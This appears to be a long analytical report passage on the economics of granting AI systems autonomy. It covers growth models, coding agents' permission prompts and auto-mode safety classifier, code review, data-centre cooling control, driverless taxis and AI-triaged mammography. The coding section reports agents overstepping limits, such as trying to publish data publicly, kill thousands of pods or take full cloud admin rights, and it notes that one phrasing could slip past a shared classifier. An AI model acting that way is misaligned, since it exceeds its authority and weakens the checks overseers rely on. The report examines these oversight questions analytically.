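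Spread over 20 years, those gains would add between 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and close between a sixth and three-fifths of the median gap. The upper estimates are generous because the evidence comes from particular tasks, not whole jobs. Agent World would also have such tools, but they would matter less there once agents did most of the work.

The assumption that agents can replace people completely matters even more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as links in a chain, where plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 when every task is essential. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). In their example, the tasks are cognitive work and s is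 one third.

| σ | Rise in output | Equivalent extra growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.7 points |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 points |
| 0.75 | 238% | 6.3 points |

At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, even infinitely productive AI on a third of the economy produces a gain less than a third the size of the RAND model's median gap. The calculation leaves out extra investment and new ideas, which would increase the gain over time, but it also overstates the gain by assuming infinite productivity, which no AI has.

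Perfect substitution in the RAND model leaves no task that only people can do. If AI could do everything, including physical work, σ would stop mattering, and Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth in that case. They and Sytsma therefore differ mainly over whether AI will take over the last human tasks, and how soon. Sytsma acknowledges that studies find current AI complements human labour, and that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if AI continued to do so.

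*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes agents less valuable for a different reason: their work counts only to the extent that people can verify it. In the RAND formula, this would mean multiplying N by the share of work that people can check. If they could check a tenth of it, 100 million agents would add only as much as 10 million do in the original model. Lowering the cost of checking would then raise output, just as adding agents would.

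The RAND model also assumes that people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their users and society want. This makes Agent World a best case, because an economy that had to keep supervising its agents or repair the damage they did would gain less.

Leaving out rival countries could bias the comparison in either direction. A country that used only AI tools might import technology and cheap goods from one that used agents, and recover some of the lost growth. It might also lose economic and military power to that country, a loss that the model's GDP figures do not include.

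### Other growth estimates

Forecasts of growth from AI in general vary even more than the RAND runs suggest. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Neither estimate separates advice from autonomous action, but the higher one is several times the 0.2 points that tools add to growth in the RAND model.

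Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI follows past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. The paper is preliminary, and its forecasts rest on uncertain measurements because its history of which tasks were automated comes from asking ChatGPT.

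Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, because it expects automation to come earlier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

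The weak-links model can also be used to estimate roughly how much output would be lost by reserving a few decisions for people. If people permanently kept 5% of tasks while AI became infinitely productive at the rest, the economy would be about 3.6 times as large, according to the formula above with σ at 0.3. That is close to the RAND model's average for Agent World. But growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

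The losses also come late. In the slower of their two futures, an economy in which people keep about 3% of tasks follows almost the same path as a fully automated one for 75 years. In the faster one, reserving some tasks prevents an explosion in incomes before 2060. The reserved tasks could include approving critical actions, provided this stayed a small part of the work. An economy that used AI only for advice would leave people with far more than 5% of tasks, so its losses would be larger and come sooner.

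AI's risks may come before its large economic gains. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains have to wait until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, whereas breaking a single link can do great harm. An attacker could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system while most of the economy still depended on people. If Jones is right, keeping critical authority from AI would sacrifice the least economic output in the years when this protection first became valuable.

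### What companies report so far

Company profits do not yet show gains on the scale of Agent World. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large companies using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller companies doing so stayed at 22%.

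AI may have produced value that the flat figure misses, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. In the survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Slower steps elsewhere in a company may also limit its overall gains, as the weak-links argument predicts. However, companies have had little time to reorganise around agents, and the survey relies on respondents' beliefs about profits.

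About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to use agents at scale in most business functions. Nearly three-quarters of these organisations had redesigned their work, compared with a quarter of the rest, and they spent more on AI. The group had only 92 respondents, too few to separate the effect of agents from these other differences. These organisations were also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI's output. Neither Tool World nor Agent World includes this combination of wider agent use and deliberate human checks.

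## Code and computer operations: what happens when approval is removed

Software is the best place to see what happens when people stop approving an AI system's actions, because software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API. Software engineering accounted for almost half of them, and no other field for more than a few per cent. The study also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic says Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

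### Where a person can stop a coding agent

A coding agent works in a loop. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model chooses an action, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop runs until the model finishes the task or asks a question, or until the developer interrupts. A person may have to give approval at four points.

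| Gate | When it comes | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before the work starts | Whether the agent's proposed approach is the right one |
| Permission prompt | Before a single action | Whether the agent may edit this file or run this command |
| Code review | After the agent has finished its changes | Whether the changes may join the team's shared code |
| Release | After the changes have joined the shared code | Whether users get the new version |

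Developers submit finished changes as a pull request, which colleagues can read, send back or merge into the shared code. A merge can be undone, but a command takes effect at once, on the developer's computer and on any system it can reach. If the developer is logged in to the company's live database, a single command can delete customer records without code review or release, and the permission prompt is the last chance for a person to stop it.

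According to Staufer and colleagues, Claude Code used to have read-only access by default and needed the user's approval to edit a file or run a command. Users could write rules that approved certain commands in advance, or choose a mode that skipped approval altogether.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many users did loosen the approval requirement. In Anthropic's February study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median uninterrupted run stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

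Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In Anthropic's interpretation, beginners seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of runs alone.

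The reasons people gave for interrupting Claude suggest that they were mostly steering its work. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected a mistake, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the other common cases, users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they needed. These five most common reasons cover about two-thirds of interruptions, and preventing damage is not among them. The shares are approximate because Claude sorted the reasons into categories. Interrupting also prevents harm only if someone notices the problem in time, and a command that deletes a database may take less than a second.

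Anthropic argues from these results that governments should not require people to approve every action, because such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company profits when its agents run for longer, but its data partly support its argument. Only 0.8% of the actions in the larger sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that needed approval only for those would stop to ask a person about once in 125 actions.

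In the same data, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as searching for unknown security flaws or writing a compiler, so people oversaw the work less where it was harder to follow. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude rated the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Replacing the person with an automated check

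In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for everyone on its individual and team plans who had not chosen another setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, an AI system that examines each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment, and allows the rest. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

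On 22 October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. By 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unofficial guide. Sessions started by a script still begin in manual mode.

Anthropic's case begins with the fact that users approved 97% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve them too, so this rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A plan comes once per task and describes the whole approach, whereas prompts come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work.

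Many users had already removed the prompts themselves. By June, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance. Many of those rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approval.

To measure how well people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. Anthropic's published totals imply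 the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

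The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, while the testers let through 910, nearly eight times as many. On those figures, switching to the classifier reduces harm unless agents issue about eight times as many dangerous commands as before. They may well issue more, because the change is meant to let them run unattended for longer. Nuro, a self-driving company and Anthropic customer, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have pull requests ready by morning.

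When a person must approve each command, the agent formally has no authority over the computer. In auto mode, it has authority within the limits the classifier enforces. The experiment suggests that the practical difference is smaller, because a user who approves 95% of dangerous commands after an hour of prompts has already given the agent de facto authority. In auto mode, the classifier removes some of that authority.

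### How far to trust these results

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers also had nothing at stake, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, which would make 13.6% too generous.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would also have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, cites Anthropic's figures for an earlier version in real use, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The paper tested that version on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits on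 what the agent was allowed to do were not. The classifier missed significantly more than 17% of dangerous actions, largely because it did not check edits to files.

That is a harder test than a clearly dangerous command, and probably a more realistic one, since an agent that has no harmful goal is more likely to overstep a vague instruction than to do something obviously destructive. The evaluation predates the improvements Anthropic described in August, which it made with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and over two weeks the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic never saw, which suggests that Anthropic had not simply adjusted it to fit the examples provided. Anthropic warns against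 reading 7% as the miss rate for ordinary use.

Independent commentators mostly accept that the change improves on what people did before. The LessWrong post *Claude Code Codex and Agentic Coding 7 Auto Mode* calls auto mode not entirely safe, but a lot safer than skipping permissions, and notes that many people were clicking yes mostly without thinking. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses it, which shows that they trust it, though Anthropic's engineers also know its weaknesses better than most customers do.

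Inattentive users make separate mistakes at separate times, but they all share one classifier. If someone finds a way to phrase a command so that the classifier lets it through, the same phrasing could work against every user until Anthropic fixes it. No one could detect that risk in advance from the published averages.

### What damage looks like

Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, during a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which cloud software runs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full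 administrative control of the cloud account.

Nobody had asked for these actions, and no outsider had tricked the agent. In each case Claude was trying to complete an ordinary task and chose a method far broader than the task needed. Code review would not have helped, because none of the actions involved merging code. A company that carefully reviews every pull request could still lose its training jobs this way if an agent can run commands on its cloud account.

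Anthropic also looked for harm that was not prevented. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded the worst outcome in each session from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a live database counted as 7. Harmful actions rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

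These are some of the few figures on damage by coding agents in real work, but they cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such damage is. The comparison between the two modes is also less reliable than it looks, because users choose their mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work touches live systems. If the safety systems flag sessions partly because the classifier blocked something, the auto-mode group would also include more harmless sessions. The 6.3% does show that serious damage occurred in sessions where a person was supposedly approving the agent's actions.

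In tests outside ordinary coding work, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That is sensible if they do it rarely, but the tester experiment suggests that a person asked for approval fifty times in an afternoon would catch very little.

### How much the removed prompts were worth

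Among companies that adopted auto mode on its team and business plans, Anthropic reports that auto-mode users shipped about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't indicate that it assigned users to the mode at random, and more productive developers may be more likely to switch. If the whole gain did come from removing prompts, Amdahl's law implies that prompts and the waiting they caused had taken up about a fifth of the work time, because finishing 1.25 times as much work in the same time means each piece takes 20% less time.

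Losing a fifth matters, but it is far less than the 99% lost in the earlier example of an AI that works 1,000 times faster than a person.

A pull request is also only a proposed change, so the value of 25% more of them depends on what happens at the later checks.

### Code review gives way

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company when agents wrote most of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

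The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because output was growing across the company for other reasons. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compare each developer with coworkers in the same month whose use of AI had not changed, and they arrive at a gain of 46%. Two methods that are more cautious give gains of only about 14% to 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

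The extra output does not seem to come from people gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. New features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance, and at most a fifth of the gain came from developers working on more days. These figures do not measure how useful the extra code was.

By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The company did not try to review everything as carefully as before, and could not have done so.

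| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work went through without it. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests and reviewers had kept the same pace, the number of pull requests could have grown only about 1.5-fold, in line with the number of reviewers, instead of 3.1-fold. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, assuming the shares and totals start from the same date.

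Removing this gate therefore had a large economic value, at least as the company measured output. The measured harm was small. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair or security holes that nobody has found. Reversals are also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a company can have a flat reversal rate for years before one bad change causes a serious loss.

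A reviewer may read carefully and still approve without comment, so the table cannot show exactly how much scrutiny was lost. Review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how colleagues treat AI-written code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code.

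### More code, few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of what reaches users, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work while the developer watches and approves; and agents that take a whole task and return a pull request. The table gives output after adopting all three, relative to output without them.

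| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a weak-links model like the one Jones and Tonetti apply to the whole economy. At each stage, developers combine the previous stage's output with their own effort in reviewing, coordinating and deciding. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two best fits the data. At a stage where a 1% increase in incoming code raises output by 0.5%, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

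The study does not show that human approval is holding back a nearly threefold gain. Commits rose by 180% with all three generations of tools, but the 30% rise in releases excludes the most autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, that the researchers calculated no release effect for these agents because they are designed so that they cannot release software. Without them, commits still rose by about 140%, so this restriction explains only part of the gap between commits and releases.

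People also do more than approve work at the later stages. They have to decide what to build, fit the parts together, test the result with real users and promote it. Permission to release software would not by itself enable an agent to do all of that. According to the study's app store data, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but use of new apps in their first three months has not. A larger share of new apps now fails to find even a small audience. Letting agents release their own work might mostly add more apps that few people use.

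These results allow a rough estimate of how much removing permission prompts adds to software releases. Agents that work alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. If the same proportion held for auto mode, a 25% increase in pull requests would raise releases by about 8%. The estimate combines two different groups of developers, and commercial teams may release more of what they write than public projects on GitHub do. But it suggests that, in software today, removing the prompts adds less to what customers receive than the rise in pull requests implies.

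### Which gates withhold authority

A gate withholds authority if the agent cannot act without passing it and the person or system in charge of it regularly stops wrong actions. Some controls that developers rely on fail the first condition. Claude Code reads a file of instructions at the start of a session, and many developers write security rules there. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such rules with the controls that the software can enforce. An automated count matched only 16.6% of the rules to an enforceable control, and labels from human annotators showed that this figure was too high. The model usually follows the other rules, but the software cannot enforce them. For example, the permission system cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because it recognises particular commands and files, not their contents.

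Permission settings can also stop applying without the user noticing. Claude Code can start helper agents, and a user can give a helper its own permission mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, that mode has no effect when the session that starts the helper is in auto mode, so a helper that a developer set up to be cautious may run without the restrictions they chose.

The permission prompt passes the first part of the test, because the agent has to wait, but fails the second, because the person approves almost everything. Plan approval is nearly the reverse. Users reject plans often enough to show that they read them, although a rejection may only mean that they wanted a different feature. But an approved plan does not restrict the commands that follow. The agent that tried to get full control of a cloud account was carrying out a reasonable request.

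Code review keeps authority from AI only as long as people do the reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of the pull requests without comment and did not look at another third. For those changes, the AI reviewers were often the only check. At most companies this is less dangerous than careless approval of commands, because a bad merge can be reversed before the new version reaches users. Where software releases each merged change automatically, that chance is lost, and code review also decides what gets released.

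The automated check stops far more dangerous actions than a tired person does, and a few of its limits are firm. For example, Anthropic designed it never to approve sending private data outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the check still misses some dangerous actions, and it replaces a person's decision with another AI system's. A company that uses it limits what the coding agent can do but accepts that no person decides on most actions.

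For most agents, a person still approves releases. That approval withholds authority only if the agent has no other route to live systems, such as a database password on the developer's computer. Keeping such passwords away from the agent, or running it in an isolated copy of the system, would have stopped the attempted shutdown of training jobs whether or not anyone was paying attention. Neither of the two productivity studies measured what a company loses by taking these precautions. The loss may be small, because users are not taking up the extra apps that developers already release.

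## Physical systems and medicine: recommendation compared with direct control

Unlike most bad software changes, a car crash or a missed cancer cannot be reversed. Engineers and doctors have nevertheless put some AI systems in direct control while keeping similar ones as advisers. The longest record comes from Google's data centres, where an AI system built with DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, advised on cooling in 2016 and was controlling it directly by 2018.

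### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Servers turn electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry out of the building. Cooling takes about 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The best settings are hard to find because there are so many combinations (ten pumps with ten speeds each allow ten billion), the machines affect one another, and the weather and server load keep changing.

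Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the first version. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the site would use energy. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would not break the operating limits. At a live site, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and overhead, the energy spent on things other than computing, by 15%. For a site that uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 that reach its servers, a 15% cut in overhead saves about 1.6% of total energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised the 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

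People carried out every recommendation by hand. Jim Gao, who led the project, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that operators grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes for instructions to type in. He also recalls being in an Iowa data centre with operators who thought the system's advice must be wrong but tried it anyway, and energy use dropped. A more cautious reviewer would have rejected the advice and missed the energy saving.

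The data centre operators asked for the change to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The new system made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If a person spent two minutes checking and entering each one, the work would take 9.6 hours a day.

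In each cycle, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that should use the least energy within its safety limits. It sends that choice to the data centre, where a separate local control system checks it against its own limits before changing any equipment. The operators wrote the first set of limits, and the engineers kept the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety. The system also discards any action it has low confidence in. If it breaks a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state.

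Operators can take over at any time, and the plant then returns smoothly to the rule-based automation that most of the industry uses. Nobody has to run the plant by hand, and the site loses only the AI's extra savings. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing cooling all by itself, while Gamble and Gao stressed expert supervision. Both descriptions are accurate, because people supervised the system but did not approve its individual actions.

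Gamble and Gao reported that direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. These 2018 figures compare several data centres with their own past efficiency, so they are not directly comparable with the 40% reported for recommendations in 2016, which came from switching the recommendations on and off at a live site. Direct control also worked within narrower limits. Google did not publish a test of the same model as adviser and as controller, so the published results show that direct control removed the labour of acting on recommendations, but not whether it saved more energy.

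Operators could keep some of the benefit of the advice even if they stopped using the system. The recommendations taught them to spread the cooling load across more machines, a practice they could write into their ordinary rules. An AI that reviewed those rules once a month might capture part of the saving without having any authority. Gamble and Gao do not say how large that part was.

### What later cooling systems add

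DeepMind and Google next tried direct control in two commercial buildings with Trane, which makes building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports this better-designed experiment. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned beforehand. The savings were smaller in hot weather, when the equipment ran close to full capacity and the AI had few choices to make.

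The AI's limits took two forms. There were 59 on the settings it could choose, which the software could guarantee, and 24 on later sensor readings, which it could only predict. Every five minutes the system generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each one, and their disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty. The system rejected a combination if

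predicted reading + α × uncertainty > limit

where α sets how cautious it is. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. Now and then it deliberately tried something less certain in order to learn.

Facility managers found it difficult to write down the limits. They could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some of their limits together ruled out every possible setting, and others were so tight that both the AI and the old controller broke them. An approval step avoids this problem, because a person can reject a bad action without having foreseen it.

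Direct control also gave the system better data. The old controller had made the same choices so consistently that a model trained on its records often predicted energy use from conditions alone, without using the settings. Luo and colleagues therefore favoured data from the AI's own period in control. That supports Gwern's argument that action improves thinking, though an adviser whose suggestions people carried out would produce similar data. Luo and colleagues call the system's outputs recommendations, even though the building's software carries them out without human involvement.

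Other teams have tried to train controllers without experimenting on live equipment. Meta trained its system in a simulator because, according to *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a controller that learns online could break service requirements or let servers overheat. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on past operating records, then let it control the air-cooling units in a large working data centre. Over 2,000 hours, it saved 14–21% of cooling energy without breaking a safety limit. They ran most of their comparisons with other methods on a small test site with 22 servers, because commercial centres do not tolerate safety violations.

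*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a form of approval. It tests proposed control policies in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant updated with live sensor data, and experts verify them. The system saved up to 4.09%.

| System | Who acts | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Operators, on the AI's advice | The same site without the advice | 40% of cooling energy |
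| Gamble and Gao | The AI, within limits | Efficiency before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| Luo and colleagues | The AI, within limits | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The AI, within limits | Conventional control | 14–21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The AI, after simulation and expert checks | Conventional control | Up to 4.09% |

The savings do not rise steadily with authority, and sites and baselines differ enough to hide any effect of authority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that the evidence from commercial buildings consists of two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

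Newer data centres have a different reason to use direct control. When thousands of AI chips start a job together, their power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Phaidra (2026), the company Gao went on to found, says that conventional controllers take three to five minutes to respond because they wait for the coolant to warm up. Its system watches the chips' power use and sends new settings to the cooling equipment in under ten seconds, which reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% in tests against well-tuned controllers. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending it to the rest of its liquid-cooled centres. These are a vendor's figures, but no operator reading email every 15 minutes could do this job. Here the AI takes over authority from a simpler automatic controller, not from a person.

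Phaidra also sells an advisory product, which answers operators' questions about their plant in ordinary language. Most operators seem more willing to accept advice from AI than direct control by it. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 71% said they would trust a suitably trained AI to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of equipment. An Uptime analyst told Dubie (2026), in *Most corporate IT is off premises*, that many operators are nowhere near handing over a lot of control tasks. The survey did not specify a type of AI, and Uptime suspects that some respondents based their answers on reports about consumer chatbots.

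Their caution makes economic sense. A site that draws 10 megawatts and uses 30% of that for cooling would save about $315,000 a year from a 15% cut in cooling energy, with electricity at $80 a megawatt-hour. According to Zhang and colleagues, nearly a fifth of serious outages cost more than $1 million. One extra $1 million outage about every three years would cancel the saving. A site ten times as large would save ten times as much, which may help explain why very large operators moved first.

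### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Supervised driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches the road, ready to take over. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. A 30-minute supervised trip takes 30 minutes of a person's attention, as an ordinary trip does. A coding agent's user can approve an hour's work in a few minutes, but a driver cannot wait until a journey ends to check it. A taxi company therefore saves no labour if it keeps a supervising driver, however good the software becomes. It would also save none with a system that only told the driver when to turn or brake.

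Private owners may still value the convenience of partial automation, but its safety benefit is less clear. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that it prevents crashes.

Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week by February 2026. That month it told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants advise the AI system but do not steer the cars. When a car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it sends them a question, and its software decides how to use the answer.

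An approval step that causes almost no delay on a normal day can become a bottleneck when many systems need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

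Waymo compared 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same cities and reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The company did the comparison itself, and its cars drive only in areas it has chosen. The mileage is also too low to show much about deaths. American roads average roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so one or two deaths would be normal over that distance.

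### Sorting scans and deciding alone

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI saved much of the labour of breast screening without making the diagnosis. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard or to screening supported by AI, which scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the readers. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

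The trial's AI group needed 44% fewer readings, according to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, against 5.0 with standard reading, with a similar rate of false alarms. Extra detections can include slow cancers that would never have caused harm, so the investigators also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 put that rate at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

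The AI had some authority in this trial because its score determined how many people read each scan, but a radiologist still read every scan. Going from two readings to one can save at most half the reading work, so sorting the scans achieved most of the saving possible with a radiologist reading each one. To save much more, a clinic would have to let the AI clear some scans alone.

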